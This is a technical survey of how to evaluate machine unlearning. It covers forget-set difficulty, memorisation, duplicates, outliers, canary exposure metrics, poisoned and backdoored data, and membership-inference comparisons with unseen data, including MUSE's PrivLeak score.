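Zhao and colleagues were mainly interested in which forget sets are difficult for unlearning methods. They scored each method by its closeness to retraining on three sets of data. Writing $\Delta$ for the difference in accuracy between the unlearned and retrained models,

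$$\mathrm{ToW} = (1-\Delta_{\text{forget}})(1-\Delta_{\text{retain}})(1-\Delta_{\text{test}}),$$

where ToW stands for "tug-of-war" and 1 is a perfect match. On CIFAR-10, the original model, with no unlearning, scored 0.99 for the low group, 0.72 for the medium group and 0.23 for the high group. Most methods also did worse as memorisation rose. SCRUB, for instance, fell from 0.99 to 0.78. SalUn did the reverse, rising from 0.77 to 0.89, because its aggressive relabelling suits images that a retrained model would get wrong.

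The two studies use "hard to unlearn" in opposite ways. Fan and colleagues call a forget set hard if the model keeps classifying it correctly, whereas Zhao and colleagues call it hard if unlearning methods give results far from those of retraining. Typical images are hard by the first definition but trivial by the second. The second definition seems more useful to me because it measures how much unlearning remains to be done.

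A forget set can be unusually easy or hard even if it wasn't chosen for difficulty. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues chose images by their distance from the average training image in the network's internal representation. Images near the average are more "entangled" with the retain set. On Tiny-ImageNet, a retrained ResNet-18 correctly classified 92% of the least entangled set, 63% of the middle set and 38% of the most entangled set, with about 64% accuracy on test images each time. Zhao and colleagues treat entanglement and memorisation as separate sources of difficulty. On CIFAR-10, however, the average memorisation score rose from 0.08 in the least entangled set to 0.39 in the most entangled, so memorisation may explain part of the effect. There is better evidence that memorisation matters independently, because among the three sets chosen by memorisation, the highly memorised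 one was the least entangled but still the hardest for most methods.

Sorting the forget set by memorisation also improved unlearning. The researchers combined 1,000 CIFAR-10 images from each of the low, medium and high memorisation groups. They left the low group alone, continued training on retained data to forget the medium group, and used SalUn for the high group. This scored 0.965, compared with 0.849 for the best of four methods applied to all 3,000 images at once. Splitting the images into three random groups instead made the methods worse, so the improvement came from sorting by memorisation. But the researchers tuned every step to match the accuracy of a retrained model, which the company doesn't have.

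### Influential examples

Mavrothalassitis and colleagues tested forget sets selected by influence. They started from a 50,000-by-50,000 table of estimates of how much training on each CIFAR-10 image changes a model's prediction on every other image. They used principal component analysis to find the main patterns in this table, in order of importance. From the first pattern, they made three forget sets, containing the 10 images that fit it most strongly, the top 100, and 500 images with 250 from each extreme. They did the same for the second pattern and added random sets of 10, 100 and 500 images.

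They measured distance from retraining with KLoM, the KL divergence of margins, as in the MNIST comparison. A margin is how strongly a model favours the correct class over the others. For each image, KLoM is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the margins of 100 unlearned models and those of 100 retrained ones, so a perfect score is zero. The margin distributions stabilised only after about 80 models of each kind.

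On a set chosen by the first pattern, the original model was close to the retrained models on validation images but far from them on forgotten images. Gradient ascent again either left the model about where it started or broke it, even with added descent steps on the retain set. On the most influential images, no run showed any sign of unlearning. Results were slightly better on random sets, where some runs brought the model closer to the retrained ones on the forgotten images but damaged it elsewhere. On one set chosen by the second pattern, a few runs brought the model closer without breaking it. Those runs used about a quarter of the compute of retraining to remove 0.2% of the data.

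The researchers suggest that influential images lie along directions to which the model is especially sensitive, so raising the loss on these images shifts its decisions everywhere. They call this an intuition and support it with a small two-dimensional example.

KLoM doesn't give the direction of a difference, so these results don't show whether the influential images are easier or harder for a retrained model than unseen ones. They show that agreement with retraining on validation images is no evidence of agreement on a selected forget set.

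### Near copies in the retain set

Suppose a user took ten photographs of a cat in quick succession and withdraws one. A model retrained on the other nine will probably be about as confident on the withdrawn photograph as on its training data. Unseen photographs usually have no near-duplicates in the training data, so a membership attack will flag the withdrawn one as a member, even though the model was trained only on photographs very like it.

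Memorisation scores can also be misleadingly low when the training set contains copies. If the cat labelled "chair" appears twice, a model trained without one copy still learns the false label from the other. Each copy's memorisation score is then close to 0, although the model has memorised the label just as strongly.

Xu and colleagues reconstructed removed images after retraining. The reconstruction stayed close to the removed image if the retain set contained altered copies of it, and looked much less like it if there were none, so the copies seem to have caused the close match.

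They also fine-tuned language models on questions and answers, with 50 paraphrases for each pair to be removed, and then unlearned only the original pair. On a small Llama model, seven of eight methods left the answers to the paraphrased questions closer to the training answers than they had been before fine-tuning. The eighth had damaged the model's ability to answer at all. The researchers didn't retrain the language models because it would have taken too much computation, so we can't tell how much of this closeness would also appear in a model retrained without the original pairs. I would guess most of it, since that model would still have trained on the 50 paraphrases.

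Copies also cause trouble for gradient ascent, as a toy example from Mavrothalassitis and colleagues shows. A small classifier gets 13 of its 14 training points right. Four of the points are identical, and two of those four are to be forgotten. Retraining on the remaining 12 points keeps the same decision boundary and gets 11 of them right. Combining descent on the retain set with ascent on the forget set gets only 10 right, because ascent on the two forgotten copies exactly cancels descent on the two retained ones, so the algorithm behaves as if all four had been removed.

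Similar images in the retain set distort the comparison only when forgotten examples have more of them than unseen examples do. *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning* (Citalamangalam Kumaran, Parakkal Unni and colleagues, 2026) removed 5,000 random CIFAR-10 images and found the most similar retained image of the same class for each. A retrained model classified 86.3% of the forgotten images and 85.9% of the test images correctly, presumably because the test images have similar neighbours too. A company that deletes duplicates from its test set but leaves them in its training set would lose this balance.

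Citalamangalam Kumaran and colleagues built those pairs to look for damage to the neighbours. One method resets the weights that matter most to the forget set and trains them again on the retain set. The resulting model was 0.31 percentage points less accurate than a retrained one on the neighbours, and 0.49 points less accurate on the retain set as a whole. Choosing weights that matter more to the forget set than to the retain set reduced these gaps to 0.04 and 0.11. But the original gap on the neighbours amounts to only about 14 of 4,575 images, and it was smaller than the gap on the whole retain set.

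### Matching the unseen set on difficulty and similarity

An obvious repair is to compare forgotten examples with unseen ones that are equally difficult and have equally similar neighbours in the retain set. An evaluator would sort both sets into groups on these two properties. If $p_S(g)$ is the share of the forget set in group $g$, and $U_g$ is the part of the unseen set in that group, the accuracy target becomes

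$$\sum_g p_S(g)\,\mathrm{Acc}(f_{\text{original}}, U_g).$$

The weighting gives the right average if, within each group, whether someone withdraws an example is unrelated to whether a retrained model would get it right. The weighting still uses the original model in place of the retrained one. The evaluator should also compare the groups one by one, because differences on easy and hard images can cancel out in the average. None of the studies above tests this repair.

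Matching forgotten data to comparable unseen data sometimes takes little work. If people withdrew photographs because of something the company records, such as blur or age group, the evaluator can sort by that property. If the reason is unknown, the evaluator needs a measure of difficulty, and the most convenient one, the original model's loss, fails badly. The original model got 100% of the highly memorised CIFAR-10 images right, so they look easy by that measure. Matching on it would pair the cat labelled "chair" with ordinary unseen chairs. The target accuracy would then be near 100%, although a retrained model gets only 23% of the highly memorised images right.

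Zhao and colleagues offer a faster substitute for the memorisation score, called the C-proxy. It averages the probability that the model gives an example's label over all the passes of training. Its rank correlation with memorisation was −0.80 on CIFAR-10 and −0.91 on CIFAR-100, and it took 17% and 8% of the time needed to retrain, respectively. This is good enough for sorting a forget set, but the C-proxy isn't suitable for pairing forgotten images with unseen ones, because training raised the probabilities of the forgotten images but not those of the unseen ones.

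Difficulty therefore has to be measured with a model that trained on neither the forgotten images nor the unseen ones. The evaluator could train many large models on subsets of the data, as Feldman and Zhang did to estimate memorisation, and score each forgotten image with the models that had not trained on it. But the average of those scores already estimates the retrained model's accuracy on the forgotten images, so the matched unseen set would add little.

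Training one small model on part of the retain set takes less compute. Its accuracy can be much lower than that of the company's classifier, because it only has to rank the images by difficulty. The classifier's results on unseen images of the same rank then give the level to expect for the forgotten images. I think this is the most promising version, though a small model could easily rank images differently from a large one.

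It would also miss copies that lie outside its share of the retain set, so similarity needs a separate check, and existing measures of it are crude. Most of the altered digits that Xu and colleagues used as copies had a cosine similarity below 0.8 to the original, so a strict threshold on pixels would miss them. Inside a classifier, even images that are not copies can have a high similarity, because the classifier places images of one class close together. Citalamangalam Kumaran and colleagues show a forgotten ship and its nearest retained neighbour with a similarity of 0.998, which does not establish that one is a copy of the other.

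There must also be enough difficult unseen examples. The highly memorised set on CIFAR-10 was about 7% of the training data. If a similar share of unseen photographs is comparably hard, a company with 5,000 unseen photographs has about 330 to compare, which gives a standard error of about 2.3 points. A company with 200 has only 13, and a standard error of nearly 12 points. A carefully checked test set may contain no mislabelled photographs. The evaluator could then deliberately mislabel some unseen ones, if they know roughly how the original mistakes arose.

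All this requires the labels of both sets, and the similarity check also requires the retain set. An outside auditor who can only query the model cannot know that nine photographs of the same cat are still in the training data.

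## Forget data unlike the rest of the training set

Some training examples come from a different source than the rest, unlike blurry photographs, which are harder than average but come from the same cameras as the others. Suppose a translation model's training text is nearly all ordinary sentences but includes a randomly generated ten-character password, and the password's owner asks the developer to remove it. If the developer uses unseen sentences to set the target, unlearning will stop while the model still remembers the password.

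Models can't easily predict a random password they haven't trained on. If each character is equally likely to be any of 62 letters and digits, a model's average loss on such strings is at least $\log 62$, or about 4.1, per character. A translation model's loss will probably be slightly higher, because it gives more probability to strings that form words. Ordinary text is far more predictable. The table gives invented losses for ten characters of each kind of text.

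| Ten characters of text | Original model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| The forgotten password | 3 | 45 |
| Unseen random strings | 45 | 45 |
| Unseen ordinary text | 8 | 8 |

Unlearning should raise the loss on the password from 3 to 45, but a developer who tries to match the loss on ordinary text will stop at 8. A loss of 8 means a probability of $e^{-8}$, or about 1 in 3,000. No more than about 3,000 strings can be that probable, so an attacker who tries the model's likeliest strings first will find the password within about 3,000 guesses, even though there are more than $8 \times 10^{17}$ possible passwords.

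A membership test that compares the password with ordinary text would also miss the problem, because at a loss of 8 the password looks exactly like unseen text.

### Exposure and its two extensions

Baluta, Lamblin and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning in- vs. out-of-distribution data in LLMs under gradient-based methods*, compared the removal of random strings with the removal of ordinary sentences. They started from exposure, a 2019 measure of how well a model has memorised a "canary", a random string that researchers plant in the training set. To calculate it, they generate $n$ reference strings in the same way as the canary, keep them out of training, and rank the canary among them by loss:

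$$\text{exposure} = \log_2 n - \log_2(\text{rank}).$$

With 10,000 reference strings, a canary with a lower loss than all of them has rank 1 and an exposure of 13.3. A canary in the middle of the ranking has rank 5,000 and an exposure of 1, so a typical string that the model never trained on scores 1 rather than 0. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), which uses the same measure on fine-tuned language models, warns that exposure depends on the set of candidate strings. Exposure also isn't the probability of recovering a canary, since a model may fail to write out one that ranks first.

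Generalised exposure replaces the rank with a smoother comparison and adds a retrained model. Write $L(f,x)$ for the loss of model $f$ on string $x$, and $r_1, \dots, r_n$ for the reference strings. Then

$$g(x;f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{L(f,x)}{L(f,x)+L(f,r_j)},$$

$$\mathrm{GenEx}(x) = \log_2 \mathbb{E}\big[g(x; f_{\text{retrained}})\big] - \log_2 \mathbb{E}\big[g(x; f_{\text{unlearned}})\big].$$

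If $x$ and the reference strings all have the same loss, $g$ is 0.5. It approaches 0 as the model memorises $x$. For the password, the retrained model gives $45/(45+45) = 0.5$. The next table shows how $g$ changes as unlearning raises the password's loss, if the loss on the reference strings stays at 45.

| Loss on the password | $g$ | Generalised exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (original model) | 0.06 | 3.0 |
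| 8 | 0.15 | 1.7 |
| 15 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| 45 (same as retrained) | 0.50 | 0 |
| 135 | 0.75 | −0.6 |

A negative generalised exposure means over-forgetting. Generalised exposure also gives a lower bound on $\varepsilon$ in the formal definition of unlearning. Because $g$ lies between 0 and 1, its average can differ between unlearned and retrained models by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$ when $\delta$ is zero. An exposure of 1 means the averages differ by a factor of 2, so $\varepsilon$ must be at least $\log 2$, or about 0.69. In practice the bound is approximate, because researchers have to estimate the averages from a few models.

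Relative exposure does without the retrained model. It uses a second set of unseen strings, $R_x$, that resemble $x$, and measures how the original model treats them:

$$\mathrm{RelEx}(x) = \log_2 \mathbb{E}\Big[\operatorname*{mean}_{r \in R_x} g(r; f_{\text{original}})\Big] - \log_2 \mathbb{E}\big[g(x; f_{\text{unlearned}})\big].$$

This is another form of the unseen-data criterion, and like the LoTUS target, it uses the original model in place of the retrained one. Its value depends on what $R_x$ contains. With random strings, the first average is 0.5 and relative exposure agrees with generalised exposure. With ordinary text, the first average is 0.15, so relative exposure reaches zero at a loss of 8, where generalised exposure is still 1.7.

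Baluta and colleagues suggest choosing $R_x$ by similarity in the model's internal representation. They found that relative exposure tracked generalised exposure well, but they checked this only on ordinary sentences, where a poor choice of $R_x$ does less harm.

### Random strings in a translation model

Baluta and colleagues trained T5-base, a language model with 220 million parameters, to translate between English and German on about 4.6 million sentence pairs. They added six forget sets of 512 examples each, three of ten-character random strings and three of ordinary sentence pairs. Of each kind, one set appeared in the training data once, one 10 times and one 100 times. The reference sets held 10,000 other random strings and 3,003 other sentence pairs.

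The researchers used a single model trained without any of the six sets, instead of retraining a separate model for each. The six sets together contain only 3,072 distinct examples, so this probably made little difference. To unlearn a set, they applied gradient ascent to 32 examples at a time, so one pass took 16 steps.

The random strings had no words in common, unlike the 2019 canaries, which shared an opening such as "My secret is:". A model can make all such canaries less likely just by making the opening less likely. Removing one canary would then seem to remove the others, and unlearning would look more effective than it was.

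Random strings took more steps to forget than ordinary sentence pairs, but a full pass over them barely changed the model's BLEU score, which measures how closely its translations match human ones. A pass over ordinary pairs drove the pairs' exposure to its minimum and quickly damaged translation. Retraining without 512 ordinary pairs would have had almost no effect on translation, so the damage came from gradient ascent.

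After a full pass, the perplexities of the ordinary pairs were also skewed and looked nothing like the retrained model's. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, and it rises with the loss. Stopping earlier, when the average exposure was low but not yet at its minimum, brought the two distributions closer together, so the main danger for ordinary sentences was stopping too late.

It is less clear how much of the random strings the model retained. Their average exposure was still above 1 after one pass, which Baluta and colleagues interpret as meaning that the strings were much less surprising to the model than unseen ones. That follows if the figure is generalised exposure, as their plots are labelled, because complete unlearning would then give 0. But they also attribute a ceiling in the same plots to the limit of $\log_2 10{,}000$, which applies only to the rank-based measure.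 A typical unseen string scores 1 on that measure, so a value just above 1 would mean that the model had forgotten the strings almost completely.

To explain the damage to translation, the researchers looked for training sentences similar to the forgotten ones. These sentences also became less exposed, although they weren't meant to be forgotten. The exposure of similar sentences from outside the training set hardly changed, falling by at most about 0.1. Unlearning may still have affected these unseen sentences, because exposure compares a sentence with other unseen sentences and stays the same if the loss rises on all of them together. The fall in the BLEU score suggests that something like this happened.

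The experiment also shows that the unit of comparison matters. The retrained model's total loss on an ordinary forgotten pair averaged about 42. For a random ten-character string, the average can't be below 36 if the letters are all in one case, or 41 if they mix upper and lower case. A developer who compared total losses might have found a nearly correct target by accident, because a sentence pair is much longer than ten characters. Comparing losses per character would have revealed the difference.

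### Generating an unseen set

The unseen-data criterion still works for these random strings, as long as the unseen set also contains random strings. The same program generated the forgotten strings and the reference strings, so the two groups are exchangeable. A retrained model will on average behave the same on both, even if they look very different from ordinary sentences. The original model also approximates the retrained one well here, because training on one random string teaches it almost nothing about another.

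A developer can detect memorisation of a uniformly random string using arithmetic, without a retrained model or comparison set. At most $e^{30}$ of the $62^{10}$ possible passwords can have a loss of 30 or less, so a model that never trained on the password has at most about a 1 in 78,000 chance of giving it a loss that low. If the loss is 30 after unlearning, the developer can be almost certain that the model still retains the password.

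Many real secrets, such as card numbers and access codes, have a known format, so a developer can generate others like them. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) tested the removal of eight secrets, including numbers, codes and names, each from its own small model. Four of the eight removals succeeded by the paper's behavioural standard. The probability of the number 31756 fell to 0.019 in one success, while 88492 still had a probability of 0.995 in one failure.

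But there are 100,000 five-digit numbers, so a model that had learned only the format would give each a probability of about 0.00001. If 0.019 is the probability of the whole number, the secret is still nearly 2,000 times more likely than it would be under that model. Another success was the name "Dr. Chen", at 0.008. That figure is harder to judge because some names are much more common than others, and a developer would first have to decide which names to compare it with.

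The same idea works for images. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, added faint random noise to 1.5% of CIFAR-10's training images and kept a record of it. They then asked eight unlearning methods to remove the altered images. To look for leftover traces, they calculated how the model's loss on each clean image would change with small changes to its pixels. This gives a gradient $v$, which they compared with the recorded noise $\xi$:

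$$I = \frac{\langle v, \xi\rangle}{\sigma \lVert v\rVert},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. If the model has never trained on $\xi$, then $I$ follows a standard normal distribution with mean zero. Training on the altered images shifts the mean upwards, and perfect unlearning brings it back to zero.

The unseen comparison is the same image with fresh noise, so a difficult photograph is equally difficult on both sides. Most of the eight methods looked successful under an ordinary membership attack, but the noise test showed that none had fully removed the altered images' influence. The test needs only one training run, but the developer has to add the noise before training. It can therefore check an unlearning method, but not whether the method worked for a user who later withdraws a photograph without added noise.

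### A real outlier has no comparison set

Nobody has a program that generates more examples like a real outlier. Suppose a user withdraws the only photograph in the training set of a hairless cat in a Halloween costume. An evaluator could compare it with unseen photographs of cats, of hairless cats or of animals in costume. The original classifier might label 90% of the first group correctly, 50% of the second and 30% of the third. The photograph belongs to all three groups, and the exchangeability argument gives no basis for choosing between them, because nobody drew the photograph at random from any of them.

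Sometimes a request covers a group of outliers. *Efficient Machine Unlearning via Influence Approximation* (2025) looked for outliers among 58,606 training photographs of house numbers, using an isolation forest, an algorithm that flags examples that are easy to separate from the rest. It flagged 587 images, and the paper tested how well several methods removed them.

An evaluator could run the same algorithm on unseen photographs and use the ones it flags. With 5,000 unseen photographs, it would flag about 50, enough to measure an accuracy near 50% with a standard error of about 7 points. But the two groups would match only in being unusual. The forgotten photographs might be unusual because of glare and the unseen ones because of an odd typeface.

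Averages are especially uninformative when unusual examples are a small part of the deletion request. Yu and colleagues built forget sets in which most images came from a few classes, because one person's data often reflects that person's interests. The gap between unlearned and retrained models was disproportionately large for classes with few images.

Other examples may not offer a fair comparison for an outlier, but the privacy test in *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* can still compare results for the same outlier across models. When the unlearning method was based on gradient ascent, the test identified up to 54% of targeted seven-token sequences from Wikipedia text at a false alarm rate of 1%.

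Removing the most exposed examples can also expose others, as it did with CIFAR-10 images. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) reports the same effect for email addresses that a language model had memorised. The researchers trained five more models to check that the effect wasn't due to chance variation between training runs. They suspect that the newly revealed addresses had been nearly memorised from the start.

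### Why an outlier can take longer to remove

Random strings took more steps to forget than ordinary sentences, which is to be expected because their loss has further to rise. In the invented example, the loss on the password has to rise by 42, while the loss on a memorised piece of ordinary text might have to rise by only 3, from 5 to 8. Even if the loss on the password rises five times as fast, it will take nearly three times as long to reach its target.

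This also helps reconcile two results that seem to conflict. *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* (2026) trained CIFAR-10 networks on images with different amounts of added noise. Networks trained on noisier images memorised more, and their loss on the forget set rose faster during unlearning, so the paper concludes that memorisation makes unlearning easier. It measured how fast the loss rose, but the time needed to match a retrained model also depends on how far the loss has to rise.

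*The Utility and Complexity of In- and Out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning* (Allouah, Kazdan et al., 2024) proves that a single outlier can make unlearning slower than retraining. Its main results assume that the loss is strongly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. Neural networks don't satisfy this assumption, but it makes the effect of an outlier easy to calculate.

The basic method trains a model until its weights are close to the point where loss on the full training set is lowest. When a deletion request comes, it continues training from there on the retain set, then adds random noise to the weights to hide any remaining difference. The time needed depends on the distance between the lowest-loss points for the full training set and the retain set.

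This distance is small if all the data come from one distribution and each example's influence on the weights is limited. The method can then remove a fixed share of the training set without exceeding a given error, however many weights the model has. This holds even for the worst possible choice of examples to delete.

Without such a limit, an outlier breaks this guarantee. Take a model that consists of one number, $\theta$, with a loss of $\tfrac12(\theta - z)^2$ for each example $z$. The best $\theta$ is the average of the examples. Suppose 999 retained examples average 0 and the one to be forgotten is 1,000,000. The original model is at 1,000, while the retrained model would be at 0. A developer who started afresh from 1 would be a thousand times closer to the retrained model. If every step halves the distance, the original model needs about ten more steps than the fresh start. A larger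 outlier would widen the gap. For an average, the developer could subtract the outlier directly, but most models have no such shortcut.

Allouah and colleagues propose preventing the problem during the original training. At each step, their second method calculates a change to each weight from each example, discards the largest and smallest changes, and averages the rest. The outlier of 1,000,000 would have almost no influence, so the original model would already be close to a model retrained without it. In a regression test with 1,000 examples, some with shifted labels, unlearning could take ten times as long with the basic method as with this one.

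The method requires the developer to decide how much to discard before anyone requests a deletion. The algorithm also can't distinguish corrupted examples from rare but correct ones, so it may learn less from, for example, the only hairless cats in the training set. The method doesn't help with a model that is already trained.

Van Waerebeke, Lorenzi and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Reduced (ε, δ)-Unlearning using Forget Set Gradients*, avoid unlimited outliers by assumption. They allow the forget set and the retain set to have nothing in common, but cap the pull of each example at some value $G$. If the forget set makes up a share $s$ of the data and $\mu$ is the minimum steepness of the bowl, the two lowest points are at most

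$$\frac{s}{1-s}\cdot\frac{G}{\mu}$$

apart. For a forget set of 1%, this is about 1% of $G/\mu$, even if the data are very strange. Their method also uses the forgotten examples to guide unlearning. At the original model's lowest point, the pulls from the forget set and the retain set cancel exactly, so the forgotten examples provide information about which way the model should move. When the required error is small enough, the method provably needs fewer steps than any method with the same formal guarantee that ignores the forget set.

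A third analysis, *Leveraging Per-Instance Privacy for Machine Unlearning* (Sepahvand, Thudi and colleagues, 2025), estimates how hard each example is to unlearn. It calculates a "privacy loss" from how strongly the example influences the weight updates during training. The privacy loss limits how different the trained model can be from one trained without that example. For a single example, the bound on the number of unlearning steps grows with the logarithm of the privacy loss, so each doubling of the privacy loss adds at most a roughly constant number of steps.

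Sepahvand and colleagues tested this by sorting images from CIFAR-10 and the house-number collection by privacy loss and forming forget sets of 1,000. Sets with a higher average privacy loss took longer to come within 5% of a retrained model's results. Selecting images by privacy loss also produced slower sets than selecting them by the C-proxy. However, the tests used ordinary images of varying difficulty, and the bound doesn't extend well to groups. When they tried the existing theory for whole forget sets, it couldn't distinguish sets that needed very different numbers of steps.

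### Poisoned data

Attackers can create outliers on purpose. *Hard to Forget* (2021) describes users who contribute specially designed data and later ask for its removal, so that the developer has to spend far more computation on unlearning. The second method from Allouah and colleagues has the first theoretical guarantee against this kind of attack.

More often, an attacker wants to change what the model does. In a targeted attack, slight changes to some training images make the model misclassify one particular test image. Comparing the forget set with an unseen set doesn't test that image. The unlearned model may respond to the altered training images as it does to unseen ones and still misclassify the attacker's target.

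Pawelczyk and colleagues therefore measured the harm directly. They gave each of the eight methods the complete list of poisoned examples and up to 10% of the computation used for the original training. No method removed every kind of poison. One attack altered 750 CIFAR-10 images to reduce general accuracy, which fell to 81.7%. Further training on the clean images raised it to 87.7%, close to the 89.2% from retraining, but the same method usually failed against targeted attacks and the random noise. Gradient ascent reduced accuracy to 10%, the same as guessing.

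The researchers suggest two explanations. Poisoned examples may move the model further than ordinary ones do, and they may move it in directions that more training on clean data can't reverse. Experiments with simple linear models supported both explanations. The second is consistent with Van Waerebeke and colleagues' finding that a method can perform better by using the forgotten examples.

*MUBox* (2025) also found that success depended on the type and scale of the attack. One method kept its test accuracy when it removed 2,500 images with wrong labels but not when it removed 5,000.

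Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025), in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, attribute some of this variation to how regular the corruption is. Random wrong labels have no pattern, so the model has to memorise each one. A backdoor is highly regular. For example, an attacker might put the same small coloured patch on some pictures of lorries and label them "cat", which teaches the model to call anything with the patch a cat.

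Generating new examples for comparison worked for random strings, but it fails when the corruption follows a regular pattern. An evaluator can create an unseen set by adding the patch to new pictures of lorries. But the original model classifies these as cats too, because it has learned a general rule linking the patch to cats. It therefore treats the forgotten and unseen pictures alike and passes the comparison before any unlearning. A retrained model would classify both groups as lorries. As with the removal of a whole class, unlearning should change the original model's behaviour on unseen examples.

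Retraining can fail if the developer has found only some of the poisoned images, because the others stay in the retain set, and a few images with the patch are enough to teach the model the rule again. Leftover random wrong labels do less harm, since each affects little beyond its own image. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, attackers manipulated 1% of the training data, and retraining failed to undo the damage even when the developer knew 80% of the manipulated examples. Selective synaptic dampening removed one backdoor when the developer knew only 10% of them.

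Schoepf and colleagues found that existing methods work for some combinations of regularity and discovery rate and fail badly for others. Their method, REM, adds new neurons to the network, steers the remaining corruption into them, then switches them off. It performed well on random wrong labels, swapped classes and backdoors when between 10% and 100% of the corrupted images were known. They judged success by whether the model gave the corrupted images their true labels and stayed accurate on clean ones. This test requires the true labels, but not a retrained model or an unseen set of corrupted images.

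## Finding a fair unseen comparison set for language models

Suppose a newspaper asks a developer to remove 1,000 of its 2023 articles from a language model. The developer trained the model on nearly everything the paper had published by then, so the only unseen articles are from 2025. These cover different events, so a test that compares the two groups partly measures the effect of their different dates.

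A model retrained without the 1,000 articles would still have trained on thousands of others from 2023 about the same politicians and court cases, so it would predict the forgotten articles better than the 2025 ones. Suppose its loss per word averages 2.8 on the forgotten articles and 3.0 on the unseen ones, and both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.4. A loss-threshold attack would then have an AUC of 0.64, even though the model never trained on any of the 1,000 articles. To bring the AUC down to 0.5, the developer would have to raise the loss on the forgotten articles to 0.2 above the retrained model's, which is over-forgetting.

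A poorly matched unseen set can also make incomplete unlearning look complete. If the unseen articles were mostly formulaic stock market reports, a retrained model would predict them better than the articles meant to be forgotten. Its AUC would be below 0.5, and a model that still retained information from some of those articles could score exactly 0.5.

### Telling the texts apart without the model

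*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) examined eight published datasets for testing membership inference on models trained on web data. For each one, the researchers built a "blind" attack that looks only at the texts and never queries a model. All eight beat the best published attack that had access to a model. The table shows results for five of the eight, as the percentage of members that each attack found at the stated false alarm rate.

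| Members and non-members | Measure | Best attack with a model | Blind attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia event pages from before 2017 and after the start of 2023 | Found at 5% false alarms | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| Passages from older books and from books first published in 2023 or later | AUC | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Research papers from before March 2023 and from March 2023 | Found at 1% false alarms | 5.9% | 10.6% |
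| Research papers from February 2023 and from March 2023 | Found at 1% false alarms | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Image captions, with non-members chosen to resemble members | Found at 1% false alarms | 2.5% | 8.9% |

The blind attacks are simple. On the Wikipedia pages, checking the latest date mentioned in the text found 52.3% of the members, and a separate classifier that only counts words found 94.7%. For the third row, Das and colleagues guessed "member" if a paper cited nothing from 2022 or later. On the books, the AUC was still 0.80 when no author appeared in both the classifier's training and test data, so the books differ in more than their authors' favourite names and phrases.

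Choosing texts from adjacent months removes most of the problem. With papers from February and March 2023, the blind attack found 2.7% of the members, compared with 1% for guessing. But "GPT-4" was still about 25 times as common in the March papers, because OpenAI released that model on March 14.

The member and non-member captions differ for reasons other than date. The collectors machine-translated the non-member captions into English, then selected ones that a classifier found hard to distinguish from the members on average. Some unusual captions were still easy to recognise, and stray Russian letters were among the best clues. Matching two sets on average can therefore leave a few examples easy to identify, and attacks at low false alarm rates rely on those examples.

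A successful blind attack shows that the two groups differ, but not how much of another attack's score comes from that difference. *Shift-aware score transport for privacy auditing without retraining* (2026) gives more direct evidence. It fine-tuned GPT-2 on research papers from February 2023, using papers from February 2026 as the unseen set, and also tested image models. In both cases, the estimated privacy leakage rose substantially when the unseen data came from a different distribution. With images from CINIC-10, correcting for this lowered the estimate from 2.00 to 0.59, so most of the apparent leakage came from differences between the images. On the usual scale for this measure, 2.00 means that an attacker could be right about 84% of the time, and 0.59 about 62%.

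### Correcting for the difference

The best remedy is for the developer to set aside a random sample of every source, such as 1%, before training. The held-back newspaper articles will then have the same dates, topics and style as those used for training, and the exchangeability argument will apply to a random forget set. Das and colleagues likewise recommend testing attacks on models whose developers made a clear split between training and test data.

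For a model already trained without such a split, an evaluator can try to measure how much of the result is due to the texts alone. *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) runs the same test on a second, "blind" model trained on entirely different data. Any accuracy on the blind model must come from differences between the two datasets being compared, so only accuracy above that level counts as evidence of membership.

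But the blind model should be trained on the other 2023 articles and not on the 1,000 forgotten ones, which makes it nearly a retrained model. A model trained on no 2023 news might predict the newspaper's 2023 and 2025 articles equally badly. Its AUC would then be 0.5, and the evaluator would wrongly attribute a retrained model's AUC of 0.64 to memorisation.

*Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026) uses propensity scores, a standard tool for comparing groups that were not randomly assigned. A propensity score is the estimated chance that an example with certain features belongs to the training set. The audit uses these scores to discount correct guesses about membership that the features already explain. In a controlled test with synthetic data, this correction removed the false signal caused by differences between the training and comparison data but kept the evidence of real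 leakage.

Weighting works only if the two groups overlap. In one experiment, generated images differed so much from the training images that the audit could not give a meaningful estimate. Synthetic images were good enough for LoTUS because it takes just one accuracy figure from them, but an attack can use any difference between the groups. The newspaper's articles could have the same problem. If nearly every 2025 article mentions something that happened after 2023, hardly any could pass for a 2023 article, and weighting cannot create more.

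### The privacy-leakage score in MUSE

Another approach accepts the mismatch and measures its effect on a retrained model. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, a benchmark for unlearning in language models, do this with a score called PrivLeak:

$$\mathrm{PrivLeak} = \frac{\mathrm{AUC}(f_{\text{unlearned}}; S, U) - \mathrm{AUC}(f_{\text{retrained}}; S, U)}{\mathrm{AUC}(f_{\text{retrained}}; S, U)}.$$

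$S$ is the forget set and $U$ is the unseen set. The AUC is computed with the Min-K% Prob attack, which uses the least likely words in a text because a model rarely gives very low probabilities to words in a text it has memorised. Lee and colleagues define the AUC in the opposite direction from the one used so far, as the chance that a random unseen text looks more like training data than a random forgotten one. It is therefore close to 0 for a model that has memorised the forget set and close to 1 for one that has over-forgotten it.

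In the newspaper example, the retrained model's AUC is 0.36 in this direction. If the developer pushes the unlearned model's AUC to 0.50, PrivLeak is $(0.50 - 0.36)/0.36$, or +39%, and the positive sign correctly indicates over-forgetting. The size of the percentage means little, however, because it depends on which direction is used. In the usual direction, the unlearned model's AUC is still 0.50 but the retrained model's is 0.64, so PrivLeak is −22%.

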